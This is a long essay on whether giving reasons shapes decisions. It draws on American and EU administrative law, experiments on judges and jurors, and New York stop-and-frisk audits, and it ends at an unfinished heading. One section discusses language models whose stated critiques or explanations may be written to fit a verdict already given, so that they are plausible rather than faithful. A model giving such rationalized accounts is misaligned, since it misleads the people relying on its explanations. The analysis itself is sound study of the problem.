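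An officer whose manager sends back weak explanations may also learn to write better explanations instead of making better decisions, because that is usually easier. Still, the need to sound respectable may change her conduct somewhat. Stiglitz cites the political theorist Jon Elster's phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the idea that people adjust what they want to reasons that others could accept. An officer who can't admit to distrusting roofers may treat them better, although her forms will be no more truthful.

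In *Reasoned Administration*, Mashaw (2007) defends the duty to give reasons with an argument that doesn't depend on whether reasons change decisions. He argues that an authority that coerces people without giving reasons treats them as objects of power rather than as citizens who can judge what it does. But this argument seems to require true reasons, since a roofer who receives a false one can't judge the bank's actual reason for refusing him.

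### Holding officials to the reasons they gave

Review would accomplish little if an official could wait to hear the objections and then give a reason that answered them. American courts try to prevent this with a rule from *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was overseeing the reorganization of a utility holding company. While successive plans were before the SEC, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, about 8% of the total. The SEC found that they had acted honestly, disclosed what they were doing and paid a fair price. But it approved a plan under which other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company, while the managers would have to surrender the shares they had bought at cost plus 4% interest. It explained that it was applying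 principles the courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. Holding office did not by itself make it improper for directors to trade their company's stock. The SEC's lawyers then argued instead that the agency knew from long experience that managers have a strategic advantage during a reorganization. The Court agreed that the SEC had broad powers to protect investors and might have been able to justify its order on such grounds. But the SEC had not relied on them when it made the order, so the Court could not uphold the order on those grounds.

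Courts don't usually limit decision-makers to the reasons they gave. As Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they regularly uphold legislation on grounds Congress never stated, and an appeals court can affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reason. But in *Chenery*, the Court explained that some questions of policy belong to the agency alone. If judges supplied a policy reason the agency had not adopted, they would be making the agency's decision for it.

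The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result but gave new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The managers had gained only a better explanation. The SEC may have thought the question through again and honestly come to the same answer, or it may have looked for a justification that would survive review, and the two decisions don't show which it did.

"Post hoc" has a narrower meaning in this area of law than in research on language models, because courts object only to reasons that first appear after an agency has acted. An official who makes up her mind on Monday, writes her reasons on Tuesday and issues the order on Wednesday has complied with *Chenery*, even if those reasons played no part in her decision. If she leaves out her true reason and first mentions it in court, the court normally won't consider it.

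Officials also have an incentive to record their reasons when they make a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation approved a highway route without stating why, and officials later supplied sworn statements for the litigation. Mashaw describes how the Supreme Court dismissed these statements as "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a fuller inquiry, in which the Secretary might have to testify. Under an earlier decision, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts generally don't question officials about their thinking if a statement from the time exists, unless there is a special sign of bad faith. A timely explanation therefore protects its writer from questioning that might show it to be false.

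*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too absolute, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. Making an agency start again can be wasteful if everyone knows what it will decide. But a court that made exceptions would have to predict the agency's decision, and officials would have less reason to explain themselves properly the first time.

### Reasons that leave something out

Courts also look at what an explanation fails to discuss. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically, and then withdrew the requirement. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal. In particular, it had given no reason for not keeping a requirement for airbags. The agency had to either consider the matter further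 or keep or amend the standard in line with its analysis.

Four of the nine justices disagreed with part of the ruling but accepted that the agency owed an explanation for dropping airbags. Rehnquist, writing for them, said the agency could keep its decision if it found a rational explanation. The loan officer would be in a similar position if her manager asked why she didn't offer the roofer a smaller loan. She could still turn the roofer down, but only after considering an option that the form has no box for.

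Mashaw sees a political advantage for judges in this approach. A court that called a regulation unreasonable could be accused of making policy, so it asks the agency to demonstrate its reasoning instead. The approach also gives some power to people who comment on a proposed rule, because an agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court. This pressure begins before the agency makes its final decision, so it is more likely to change that decision than a demand for reasons afterwards.

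### A reason the Court did not believe

In *Chenery* and *State Farm*, the problem was that the stated reasons were wrong or incomplete. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered whether the stated reason was the real one.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. But a trial judge found that Ross had been looking into the question long before the Justice Department showed any interest, Courthouse News reported. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Commerce Department "went to great lengths to elicit the request", as quoted in Steptoe's summary of the ruling.

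According to Gibson Dunn, another law firm, the Court found the rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it was plausible but not faithful. The Court voted five to four to send the matter back to the department. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," Roberts wrote, as quoted by The Texas Tribune.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, said that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he predicted a flood of similar challenges, as quoted by Mondaq. Justice Samuel Alito, also dissenting, went further, writing that federal judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL. Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues would have ruled against Ross even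 if he had been sincere, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate.

The case is weak evidence that courts can usually detect false reasons. The judges had an unusually large collection of internal documents, and Roberts said it should be rare for a court to review so much. Without those documents, they would have had only a sensible explanation from a senior official. The Court also did not forbid the question. As SCOTUSblog noted, the administration could have tried again with another justification, but it had told the justices that it needed to finalize the questionnaire within days. The census went ahead without the question.

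### The European duty

The duty to give reasons is broader in the European Union than in the United States. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. Mashaw, who discusses the provision under its earlier number, 253, points out that it covers general regulations, including some that the people affected cannot challenge directly in court. In the United States, the duty mostly depends on a person's right to a hearing or to judicial review.

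European courts can also be more flexible about when reasons are given. *Heylens* (1987) concerned a football trainer's right to work in another member state. The European Court of Justice held that the national authority had to tell him why it had refused him, but could do so later, at his request. The court wanted him to know enough to decide whether to sue. A later explanation can serve that purpose, although it is poorer evidence of what the authority was thinking when it refused him.

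A duty to give reasons may require little detail. Under the EU's principle of subsidiarity, the Union should act only where its member states could not adequately achieve the aim themselves. In *Germany v Parliament and Council* (1997), Germany complained that the legislators had not explained how a directive met this test. The European Court of Justice accepted the legislators' statement that the scale of the action made it better suited to the Community level, although much the same statement could appear in almost any directive.

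### Boilerplate and the cost of avoiding it

Under the EU's code of good administrative behavior, officials should avoid "brief or vague grounds" in decisions about individuals. American judges have similar worries about boilerplate, standard wording that fits any case. Federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones in the year to September 1994. Wald says the unpublished ones were mostly the work of law clerks, and that their typical phrases included "The precedent is clear" and "this is a garden variety dispute".

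Such sentences may well be true, and Wald thinks the results were probably right in most of these cases. But a judge could write the same sentence without having read the file, so the sentence is not evidence that she did. A higher court can't check it against the facts, and the courts' own rules usually prevented it from binding anyone in later cases. When a local bar committee applied the Washington court's criteria for publication, it questioned the decision not to publish in 40% of cases.

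The loan officer also uses standard wording, but she at least has to choose which box to tick. A choice among five boxes conveys at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information about the applicant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the Supreme Court said the decision maker should state the reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, which is more than a tick but less than a full opinion. For the roofer, the officer would name the debts she counted and the months of income she used, and a manager could compare these with the file.

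Explanations like this take time. Schauer says that trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain every ruling on an objection. Between 1986 and 2008, the number of federal appeals rose by 110% and the number of appeals judges by 15%, or about 83% more appeals per judge. Schauer doubts that laziness explains the growth of short opinions. He also sees an advantage in them, since a court can tell the parties why it ruled without committing itself to a rule it may regret.

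Agencies face a similar problem when they make regulations. Stiglitz describes a body of scholarship arguing that demands for analysis and explanation have "ossified" the process, and Mashaw accepts that the courts' demands may seriously impede regulation. Mashaw also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's well-known reply, from a 1972 dissent: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." That is fair if the official only has to write down what she already thinks, but less convincing if she also has to answer every objection a court might later consider important.

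The EU's code compromises by letting officials send standard reasons when a decision affects many people in the same way, and give a detailed explanation only to those who ask. This saves time, but an explanation written only on request can't have made the official think harder before deciding.

A duty to give reasons can also make one outcome more work than another. According to Wald, judges who dispose of an appeal without a full opinion always leave the lower court's ruling in place, and she worries that overworked judges may find this route too tempting in close cases. Mashaw points out that when Americans ask an agency to enforce a rule against somebody else, it can generally refuse without explaining why. The loan officer has to fill in her form only for refusals, so approving the roofer is less work. If refusals fell after the bank introduced the form, the cause might be more careful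 thought or a wish to avoid the paperwork.

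## Does it matter whether reasons come before or after the decision?

If giving reasons shapes decisions, the loan officer should refuse different applicants when she completes the form before making up her mind than when she completes it afterwards. If the form only records a decision she has already made, the order shouldn't matter. Researchers can test this by giving people the same case and the same form, and changing only whether the reasons or the decision comes first.

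### The same task in a different order

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), a dissertation on serving Chinese judges, includes an experiment that comes close to this ideal. Judges on a training course in Zhejiang province read about a poor man who was rushing his wife to hospital by motorcycle to give birth when he hit another man. The injured man spent 56 days in hospital and lost a lot of income. According to Liu, the law required full compensation, but sympathy for the driver was a reason to award less. Some judges wrote their reasons and then decided on the next web page, while the others decided first and then wrote their reasons.

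| | Reasons first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who ordered full compensation | 24 of 37 (65%) | 14 of 44 (32%) |
| Average award (yuan) | 183,490 | 138,402 |
| Average confidence in the decision (%) | 56 | 69 |

Both groups wrote reasons, so a difference this large is hard to explain if reasons only record a decision. With 81 judges, the true difference in the share ordering full compensation could plausibly be from about 12 to 54 percentage points. The result also comes from a single case. Liu calls full compensation the law-abiding result, but someone who thinks courts should consider hardship could say that the judges who wrote their reasons first decided worse.

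The order may not have been the only difference. If the verdict-first judges didn't expect the second page, they decided without knowing they would have to explain themselves. A loan officer who fills in her form after deciding still knows beforehand that she will have to explain her decision.

Liu suggests that the verdict-first judges were more confident because writing their reasons had convinced them they were right. But writing reasons before deciding may instead have made the other judges less confident. The second explanation fits better with a later experiment on a different case, in which judges who wrote no reasons were 72% confident, close to the verdict-first judges' 69%.

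In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments on this kind of case, in which a formal rule conflicts with a fair result. Most earlier work had studied judges' vulnerability to bias, which Katz and Zamir distinguish from willingness to depart from the rule. A judge could become stricter about the rule after writing reasons without getting better at ignoring irrelevant factors. The experiments also test whether giving reasons changes the influence of an earlier ruling that departed from the rule, which bears on Schauer's argument about later cases.

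### A bribe that should not have counted

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether an irrelevant fact influenced decisions. The dissertation includes an earlier version of the main experiments, with 145 judges from the same province.

The judges read about a woman whose handbag three robbers had snatched from her car. She chased their motorcycle and knocked them down, and one of them died. The judges had to decide whether this was self-defense or an excessive response amounting to manslaughter, and then choose a sentence. Half the judges also read that the woman was an official and that the money in the bag was a bribe, which a separate trial would address. The bribe was irrelevant to self-defense, so any effect it had on the sentence was a bias.

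Liu divided the judges further by procedure. Some decided directly, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence if told of the bribe (years) | Average sentence if not told (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

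The gap was almost a year smaller when judges wrote reasons first, and also when they waited, but each figure comes from only 20 to 27 judges. Showing that writing reduced the gap requires testing whether the gaps with and without writing differ from each other. It isn't enough that the gap was statistically significant when judges decided directly and not when they wrote first. If writing had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. For waiting, the figure is about 10%.

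The verdicts are harder to interpret. Among judges who decided directly, 71% of those told of the bribe convicted the woman, compared with 56% of the rest. The figures were 57% and 60% after writing, and 62% and 48% after waiting. The gap was almost as large after waiting but disappeared after writing. None of these gaps was statistically significant, so they don't establish that writing has an effect that waiting lacks.

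The judges' task also differed from writing an ordinary opinion, because Liu asked them for reasons that might justify a finding of self-defense and reasons that might justify manslaughter. Arguing both sides could reduce bias even if defending only one would not. The loan officer's form has boxes only for reasons to refuse, so to match Liu's procedure it would need a second set for reasons to approve.

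To check that writing didn't simply make judges ignore aggravating facts, Liu gave them a theft case and told some of them that the thief had recently served a sentence for theft, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The prior sentence added about a year whether judges decided directly or wrote first, and slightly less when they waited. This is reassuring, but the judges who wrote only had to explain why their intended sentence was appropriate. A relevant fact might have a different effect if judges had to argue both sides.

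### Writing or waiting?

If a minute's wait works as well as writing, the benefit may come from taking more time over the case. Judges who decided directly took an average of 206 seconds, compared with 284 for those who had to wait and 322 for those who had to write. The case stayed on the screen, and Liu told the waiting judges they could use the time to reread it. If so, a bank might get much of the benefit by making the officer wait a minute before she submits a refusal, without requiring a form.

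The experiment was too small to establish that writing and waiting are equivalent. The standard errors Liu reports imply that the gap after writing could be about 1.1 years larger or smaller than the gap after waiting, so writing could be considerably better or worse.

Another of Liu's experiments suggests that even an unrelated task can change a decision. Judges had to say whether a man's mistress could inherit under his will, and some first had to define a difficult legal term that had nothing to do with the case. Of these, 68% upheld the will in full, compared with 46% of the others. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, judges can become more legalistic without working out the reasons for their decision, perhaps because the task puts them in a legal frame of mind.

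The published article adds a study in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, as American judges often do with their clerks. Liu found that delegation reinforced bias. Losing the benefit of writing would explain why judges who delegate were as biased as those who decide directly, but not why they were more biased. Perhaps a judge who knows that somebody else will find the arguments feels freer to follow her first reaction. If the officer only chooses "refuse" and an assistant fills in the reason, the form probably won't make her more careful, and may make her less careful.

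Writing reasons only after deciding doesn't seem to protect judges much from bias. Liu describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which judges reached a verdict before explaining it. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant affected the verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them and discussed precedent and policy instead. In further experiments, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found that Chinese judges sometimes used a range of legal techniques to justify decisions that improper factors had influenced.

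### Tests on other judges and jurors

A larger Swedish experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017) sent professional judges and lay judges (members of the public who sit in Swedish courts) a questionnaire about a witness to an assault who had served two years for weapons offenses. Participants had to say how far his record counted against his credibility. Some first had to write reasons why it would matter and reasons why it would not.

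Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 79% of those who wrote reasons said the conviction didn't matter, compared with 76% of those who didn't write reasons. Seven of the 143 who wrote no reasons thought it counted clearly or strongly against him, but none of the 96 who wrote reasons did. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons reduced the weight judges gave to the conviction, which they consider weak evidence. Among 372 lay judges, writing reasons made no noticeable difference.

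This contradicts Liu's results less than it may seem to, because most of the Swedish judges ignored the conviction anyway, so there was little bias to remove. The groups may also have differed from the start, since writing reasons takes time and the busiest judges may have thrown the longer questionnaire away. The researchers also excluded anyone who was asked for reasons and gave none.

*Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) compared writing reasons before a verdict with writing them after it. In the first experiment, 267 mock jurors read about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation. Some gave only a verdict. Others also wrote one reason for each side, either before or after the verdict. A final group used a special verdict form, a set of factual questions whose answers determine the outcome.

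| Procedure | Odds of finding for the maid, relative to the special verdict |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 12.9 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 11.9 |
| Reasons, then verdict | 4.8 |
| Special verdict | 1.0 |

Writing reasons after the decision made almost no difference, while writing them first appears to have made jurors less likely to find for the maid. This is what we would expect if reasons can influence a decision only when they come first. But Burd and colleagues report tests comparing each procedure with the special verdict, and none comparing writing before with writing after, so the difference between those two could be due to chance.

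They also wanted to test whether writing first reduces racial bias, so they gave the maid either a name more common among Black Americans or one more common among White Americans. The name had no detectable effect on verdicts under any procedure, so there was no measured bias to reduce. About 44% of the jurors later failed a question about her race.

The special verdict had a much clearer effect. It is a kind of rationale schema that requires jurors to say whether the employer made a defamatory statement, whether it injured the maid, whether he acted with malice or reckless disregard, and whether the statement was true. The maid wins only if the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. Only 49% found malice or recklessness, so at most 49% could find for her, compared with at least 72% of jurors using the other procedures. A juror who thought the maid had been badly treated could ignore a weak point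 in her case when giving a simple verdict, but not when answering a separate question about each point. The questions a bank officer must answer before a refusal may therefore matter more than when she writes her reasons.

The wording of the request can also change an explanation without noticeably changing the decision. In *Accountability in Legal Decision-Making* (2022), Maegherman and colleagues gave people a murder case and varied how they were told to account for their verdict. People who had to explain how they reached it, or to look for evidence against their conclusion, used more of the evidence in the defendant's favor than a control group did. People who only had to justify their verdict did not use more of it than the control group. Perceptions of guilt did not differ significantly between the groups.

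### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists often ask people to talk while solving a task, so they need to know whether talking changes the thinking. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who talked and people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. People who only said whatever passed through their minds performed about as well as those who worked in silence (the average correlation was −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

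If extra time were all that mattered, thinking aloud should have helped too. The difference suggests that explaining makes people look for information they would not otherwise have considered. Giving reasons on a form is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, so filling in the form before deciding could well change the officer's decision.

The change can be for the worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson (Nisbett's co-author on the stockings study) and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55), but those who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyze their reasons focus on the ones that are easy to put into words, even if these had little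 to do with their original preference, and then change their preference to match.

Liu accepts that deliberation can harm decisions about taste but replies that judging is an analytical task. This is persuasive for calculating damages, but less so for deciding whether a witness is honest. Lending involves both kinds of judgment. Writing her reasons first should help the officer add up the roofer's debts. But if experience has given her a sound sense of which seasonal workers repay, listing five reasons may lead her to give too much weight to whatever is on the list.

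### Why a later field cannot change an earlier one

The effect of order on people has to be found by experiment, but part of its effect on a language model follows from how the model generates text. It writes one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence the verdict. The request for an explanation can, because it is in the prompt before the model writes anything. A model prompted to justify its verdict may give a different one from a model prompted only to answer, just as an officer may be more careful if she knows she will have to fill in a form. A developer can test for this by comparing a prompt that asks for a verdict and then an explanation with one that asks for the verdict alone.

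The argument also assumes that the model writes its output once and the developer keeps it. Suppose the model is equally likely to refuse or approve the roofer, and the bank's software discards any output with an unacceptable explanation and tries again. If 60% of explanations for refusal pass the check and 90% of explanations for approval do, the share of refusals among the outputs the bank keeps is

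$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.4$$

The explanation now affects the outcome even though it comes after the decision. This is similar to a judge abandoning a result because the opinion "won't write", except that here the software rejects the result.

A model with a thinking phase can weigh reasons, draft the explanation and revise its answer before it writes the JSON, even when the verdict field comes first. A developer who looks only at the fields would think the model decided before it considered any reasons. The explanation field still can't affect the verdict written above it, but reasons the model considered while thinking can, and the explanation may or may not repeat them. Moving the explanation field to the top would probably matter less for such a model than for one that writes its answer straight away. The order may hardly matter for either kind of model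 on easy questions, where researchers can often read the answer from the model's activations before it has written anything.

### When reasons first makes a model worse

Developers who use a model as a judge, to grade other models' answers, commonly have it give its reasons before its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this practice in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). Their judges read an answer to a medical or scientific question and decided whether it met a given criterion. They responded in JSON, with one field for the verdict and another for a short critique. The critique came first in one condition, the verdict came first in another, and the critique field stayed empty in a third.

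The researchers used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models, then measured how well those models answered new questions. The two models, two judges and four sets of test questions gave 16 comparisons. Putting the verdict first gave the best result, or tied for the best, in 12 of them. Putting the critique first and leaving it out each did so in three.

The advantage of giving the verdict first depended on the judge. Verdict-first was best or tied in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5 3B, the weaker judge, but in only four of eight with gpt-oss-20b. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it, which can't happen when the verdict comes first. If gpt-oss-20b reasoned before answering, as it normally does, that would also have made the order of the fields matter less.

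Many of the differences were small. When the researchers repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both judge and trainee, verdict-first scored higher than critique-first in three of four comparisons, but by less than one point each time on a 100-point scale. In the fourth, it scored 3.5 points lower.

Training results are an indirect measure of good judgment, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Verdict-first was the most accurate protocol in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than critique-first did, so they accepted more of the answers that met the criterion and more of those that didn't.

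In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when it came after the verdict. Zhang and colleagues count this in favor of verdict-first, but the same result would be expected if the model were writing its critique to fit a verdict it had already given. Similarly, if a bank moved the "decision" field to the top, its stated reasons might fit its decisions better without being any truer.

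These results seem to conflict with those of Tam and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at joining letters from a list of words when it put the answer first. But the tasks differ. A model without a thinking phase needs to write out its work on the list before it answers, and it can't do that if the answer comes first. Checking whether a medical answer mentions a side effect may need no written working, so a critique would help the judge little and give it another chance to make a mistake.

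### A template that came too late

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, March 2026) describes a case in which answering first seems to have undone the benefit of a template. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash your car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but models often recommend walking because the distance is short.

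Jo used a template that makes the model describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. In a ten-line prompt that contained little else, the template led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a second run. Jo then put the same template inside the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, which was more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

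Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion before working through the template. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. Jo calls the steps a rationalization of the first answer, but they were sound reasoning that contradicted it and came too late to change the opening words.

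Most of the failures in the main experiment don't look like this. With the first profile, no response mentioned that the car had to be there, so the model had not reasoned correctly even after answering. With the second profile, seven responses mentioned it, but five of them still didn't count as recommending driving. These five fit Jo's explanation best.

Unlike the short prompt, the long one also gave the model the role of a job candidate, set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers and included a detailed work history. Jo didn't test the short prompt after adding only an instruction to answer first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effects of these other differences. The experiment also covered only one question and one family of models, with the thinking phase off. With thinking on, the model might have taken the car into account before it wrote "Walk".

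A person who read the car-wash answer to the end would at least see that the model had reversed itself, but a bank's software might read only the "decision" field. If the model writes "refuse" there and then works out in the "reason" field that the roofer can afford the loan, the software will still reject his application.

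## Does it matter whether anyone checks the reasons?

The loan officer may take more care because she has to write down a reason, or because she expects her manager to read it. Researchers can separate these effects by asking people for reasons and varying whether they expect a review. Stiglitz reports such an experiment, based on a game in which one player decides how much money to give another. Players who had to explain their choice gave more, and the effect seemed particularly strong when they expected someone to review the explanation. Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, describes a similar pattern in how closely people's decisions followed the law. Having to write down a reason therefore probably has some effect even when people don't expect a review, and a larger effect when they do.

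Real officials have more at stake than players in a game, and researchers can rarely experiment on them. Three field studies cover police officers in New York, contracting officials in the US government, and doctors. In all three, the duty to write came with a reader, so it takes some detective work to tell which of them mattered. (For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an expected reader is a reward during training.)

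### Stop forms in New York

In 2011, New York police stopped people on the street nearly 700,000 times, about seven times as often as in 2002. Officers recorded each stop on a form with tick boxes and short fields. They were also supposed to describe the stop in their notebooks, but they didn't have to hand them in. Lawyers suing the city said audits showed officers often left out the descriptions.

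On March 4, 2013, those lawyers asked a federal court to make officers justify each stop in a written narrative, something they had been requesting for ten years. The next day, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notebook entries and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift.

Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, examined roughly 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which officers said they suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, about 3.5% of these stops turned up a weapon. Estimates that allow for trends show the rate jumping by 1 to 3 percentage points on the day of the order, depending on the statistical model. Comparing all the stops before the order with all the stops after it gives a rise of 5 points, but that figure also reflects later events such as the city's defeat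 in the lawsuit. Even a one-point rise would mean that officers found weapons over a quarter more often per stop.

The number of weapons officers found each day hardly changed at first. The share of stops that turned up a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops, up to 120 fewer a day in some estimates, and they would have found nothing in most of the stops they gave up.

Mummolo interviewed six officers about two years later. Several, though not all, took the order as a sign that their bosses were now checking up on them. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Another said supervisors used to look at the notebooks only after a complaint or when a case went to court. Officers became reluctant to stop people without strong grounds, but they still wanted to find guns, because that earned them prestige.

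These accounts suggest that having someone read the descriptions mattered more than having officers write them. Officers already had a duty to write descriptions, and the main change was that somebody would see them. But the order probably also led more officers to write them, and an officer who knows he will have to describe a stop later may think harder before making it. Nobody tested the effect of either change separately.

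Mummolo found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in how often stops produced weapons, and some sign that the rate improved most in neighborhoods with more white residents. Killings did not rise after the order. The number of weapons recovered fell over the following months and years, but Mummolo can't say whether the order contributed.

#### Fewer stops or better ones?

Perhaps any cut in the number of stops would have raised the rate. If officers always start with the people they find most suspicious, the stops they drop will be those with the weakest grounds. Suppose they make 200 stops and find seven weapons, a rate of 3.5%. If they drop 100 stops that would have found nothing, the rate doubles to 7%. If they drop 100 at random, they will find about half as many weapons and the rate will stay about the same.

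Something close to the second case happened in 2012. Weapon stops fell sharply, possibly because supervisors had become less insistent on them, but the rate barely moved. Mummolo concludes that simply letting officers make fewer stops would not have raised the rate. This is a good answer to the claim that any reduction in stops would have had the same effect, but it doesn't rule out that another kind of warning, such as a threat of discipline with no written account, would have worked just as well.

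#### Failed stops that disappear

Officers also don't seem to have raised the rate by making the same stops as before and naming a different suspected crime on the form when they found no weapon. Recorded stops fell for every type of crime. Adding many relabeled failures should have lowered the share of other stops that turned up a weapon, but that share stayed about the same. The other stops also didn't start to look more like weapon stops in details such as the location and the suspect's age.

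Officers could also have filed no form at all. Mummolo doubts that this became more common, because hiding a stop was probably riskier than reporting a failed one. If the person complained and investigators found no record, the officer would be in trouble. Officers in uniform are the easiest to complain about because their identities are on display, and the rate rose about as much in their stops as in all stops.

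By a rough calculation, if officers still reported every successful stop, they would have had to leave out about 23% of their failed stops to produce a one-point rise, and about 61% to produce a five-point rise. They would also have had to start doing this overnight. Mummolo accepts that officers may have hidden some failed stops but sees little sign that this explains the result.

### Missing forms and lenient supervisors

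More recent audits show that New York officers do often leave stops unrecorded. In 2013, a federal court ruled that the city's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution and appointed an independent monitor. The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, reports in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026) that officers had filed the required form for only 61% of the stops audited in 2024 and 71% of those audited in 2025.

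The share of stops without a form may be falling. *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) reports a share of 18% for the last quarter of 2025, down from 27% a year earlier. But that 18% is seven stops out of 38, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 33%.

These audits took place more than a decade after the order, so they can't show whether officers started hiding stops in March 2013. But they weaken the argument that officers would consider hiding stops too risky, since many now don't fill out the form even though they wear body cameras.

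The unrecorded stops also seem to differ from the recorded ones. In *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, Denerstein (2026) sent the court an analysis by Rob Voigt and colleagues of what officers said on camera. When officers documented a stop properly, they were more likely to have mentioned the reason for it and told people whether they were free to go. In unreported stops, people objected more often, and officers more often used indirect language about searching them. Officers may therefore be least likely to write explanations for the stops that most need them.

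This affects any audit that starts from the forms. The monitor judged 91% of reported stops lawful in the last quarter of 2025. If half of the unreported stops were unlawful, the true share of lawful stops would be about 84%. A bank that audits its refusal forms would likewise miss a case where the loan officer talked the roofer out of applying, because without an application there would be no refusal form.

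To find missing forms, an auditor needs evidence that the officer doesn't control. Voigt and colleagues trained a program to estimate from camera transcripts whether an encounter was really a stop. In the monitor's audit sample, checking only the quarter of encounters that the program rated most likely to be stops would have uncovered over half of the unreported stops.

Even when an officer files the form, the supervisor who reviews it may not look for problems. The table shows how four groups of reviewers judged police conduct in the first half of 2025.

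| Reviewer | Stops judged lawful (%) | Frisks judged lawful (%) | Searches judged lawful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' direct supervisors | 99 | 95 | 94 |
| Commanders | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| The police department's auditors | 92 | 81 | 82 |
| The court's monitor | 89 | 73 | 73 |

The monitor considered 11% of the stops unlawful, and the direct supervisors only 1%. If the monitor was right, supervisors caught at most one unlawful stop in eleven. They did slightly better in the last quarter of the year, when they judged 2% of stops unlawful and the monitor 9%.

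Officers seldom faced serious consequences for stops found to be unlawful. The department's auditors identified 305 unlawful stops in the first half of 2025. Local commands took no action in 97 of these cases and rejected the auditors' finding in another 29. They gave the officer instructions in 150 cases and imposed formal discipline in eight.

One of the officers Mummolo interviewed believed that supervisors went through the notes "with a fine-tooth comb". Officers may stop believing that if their supervisors approve nearly everything. Mummolo's method measures only the immediate effect of the order, not how long it lasted. The share of stops that produced weapons was still high at the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner.

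Events in southern Brooklyn suggest that disciplining officers matters as well as reading their forms. Police leaders questioned commanders from the area in December 2024 and again in January 2025 about missing forms and other failures. The commanders had mostly responded with instructions and retraining, and the failures continued. The commanders then disciplined or reassigned officers who had failed repeatedly, and disbanded one team. In the review before the next meeting, in March, only two encounters (1%) lacked a required form. By January 2026, commands in the area were again failing to discipline officers who failed repeatedly, and police leaders called them back. Discipline may not fully explain the brief improvement, since headquarters was watching the area unusually closely at the time.

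### Contracts above $20 million

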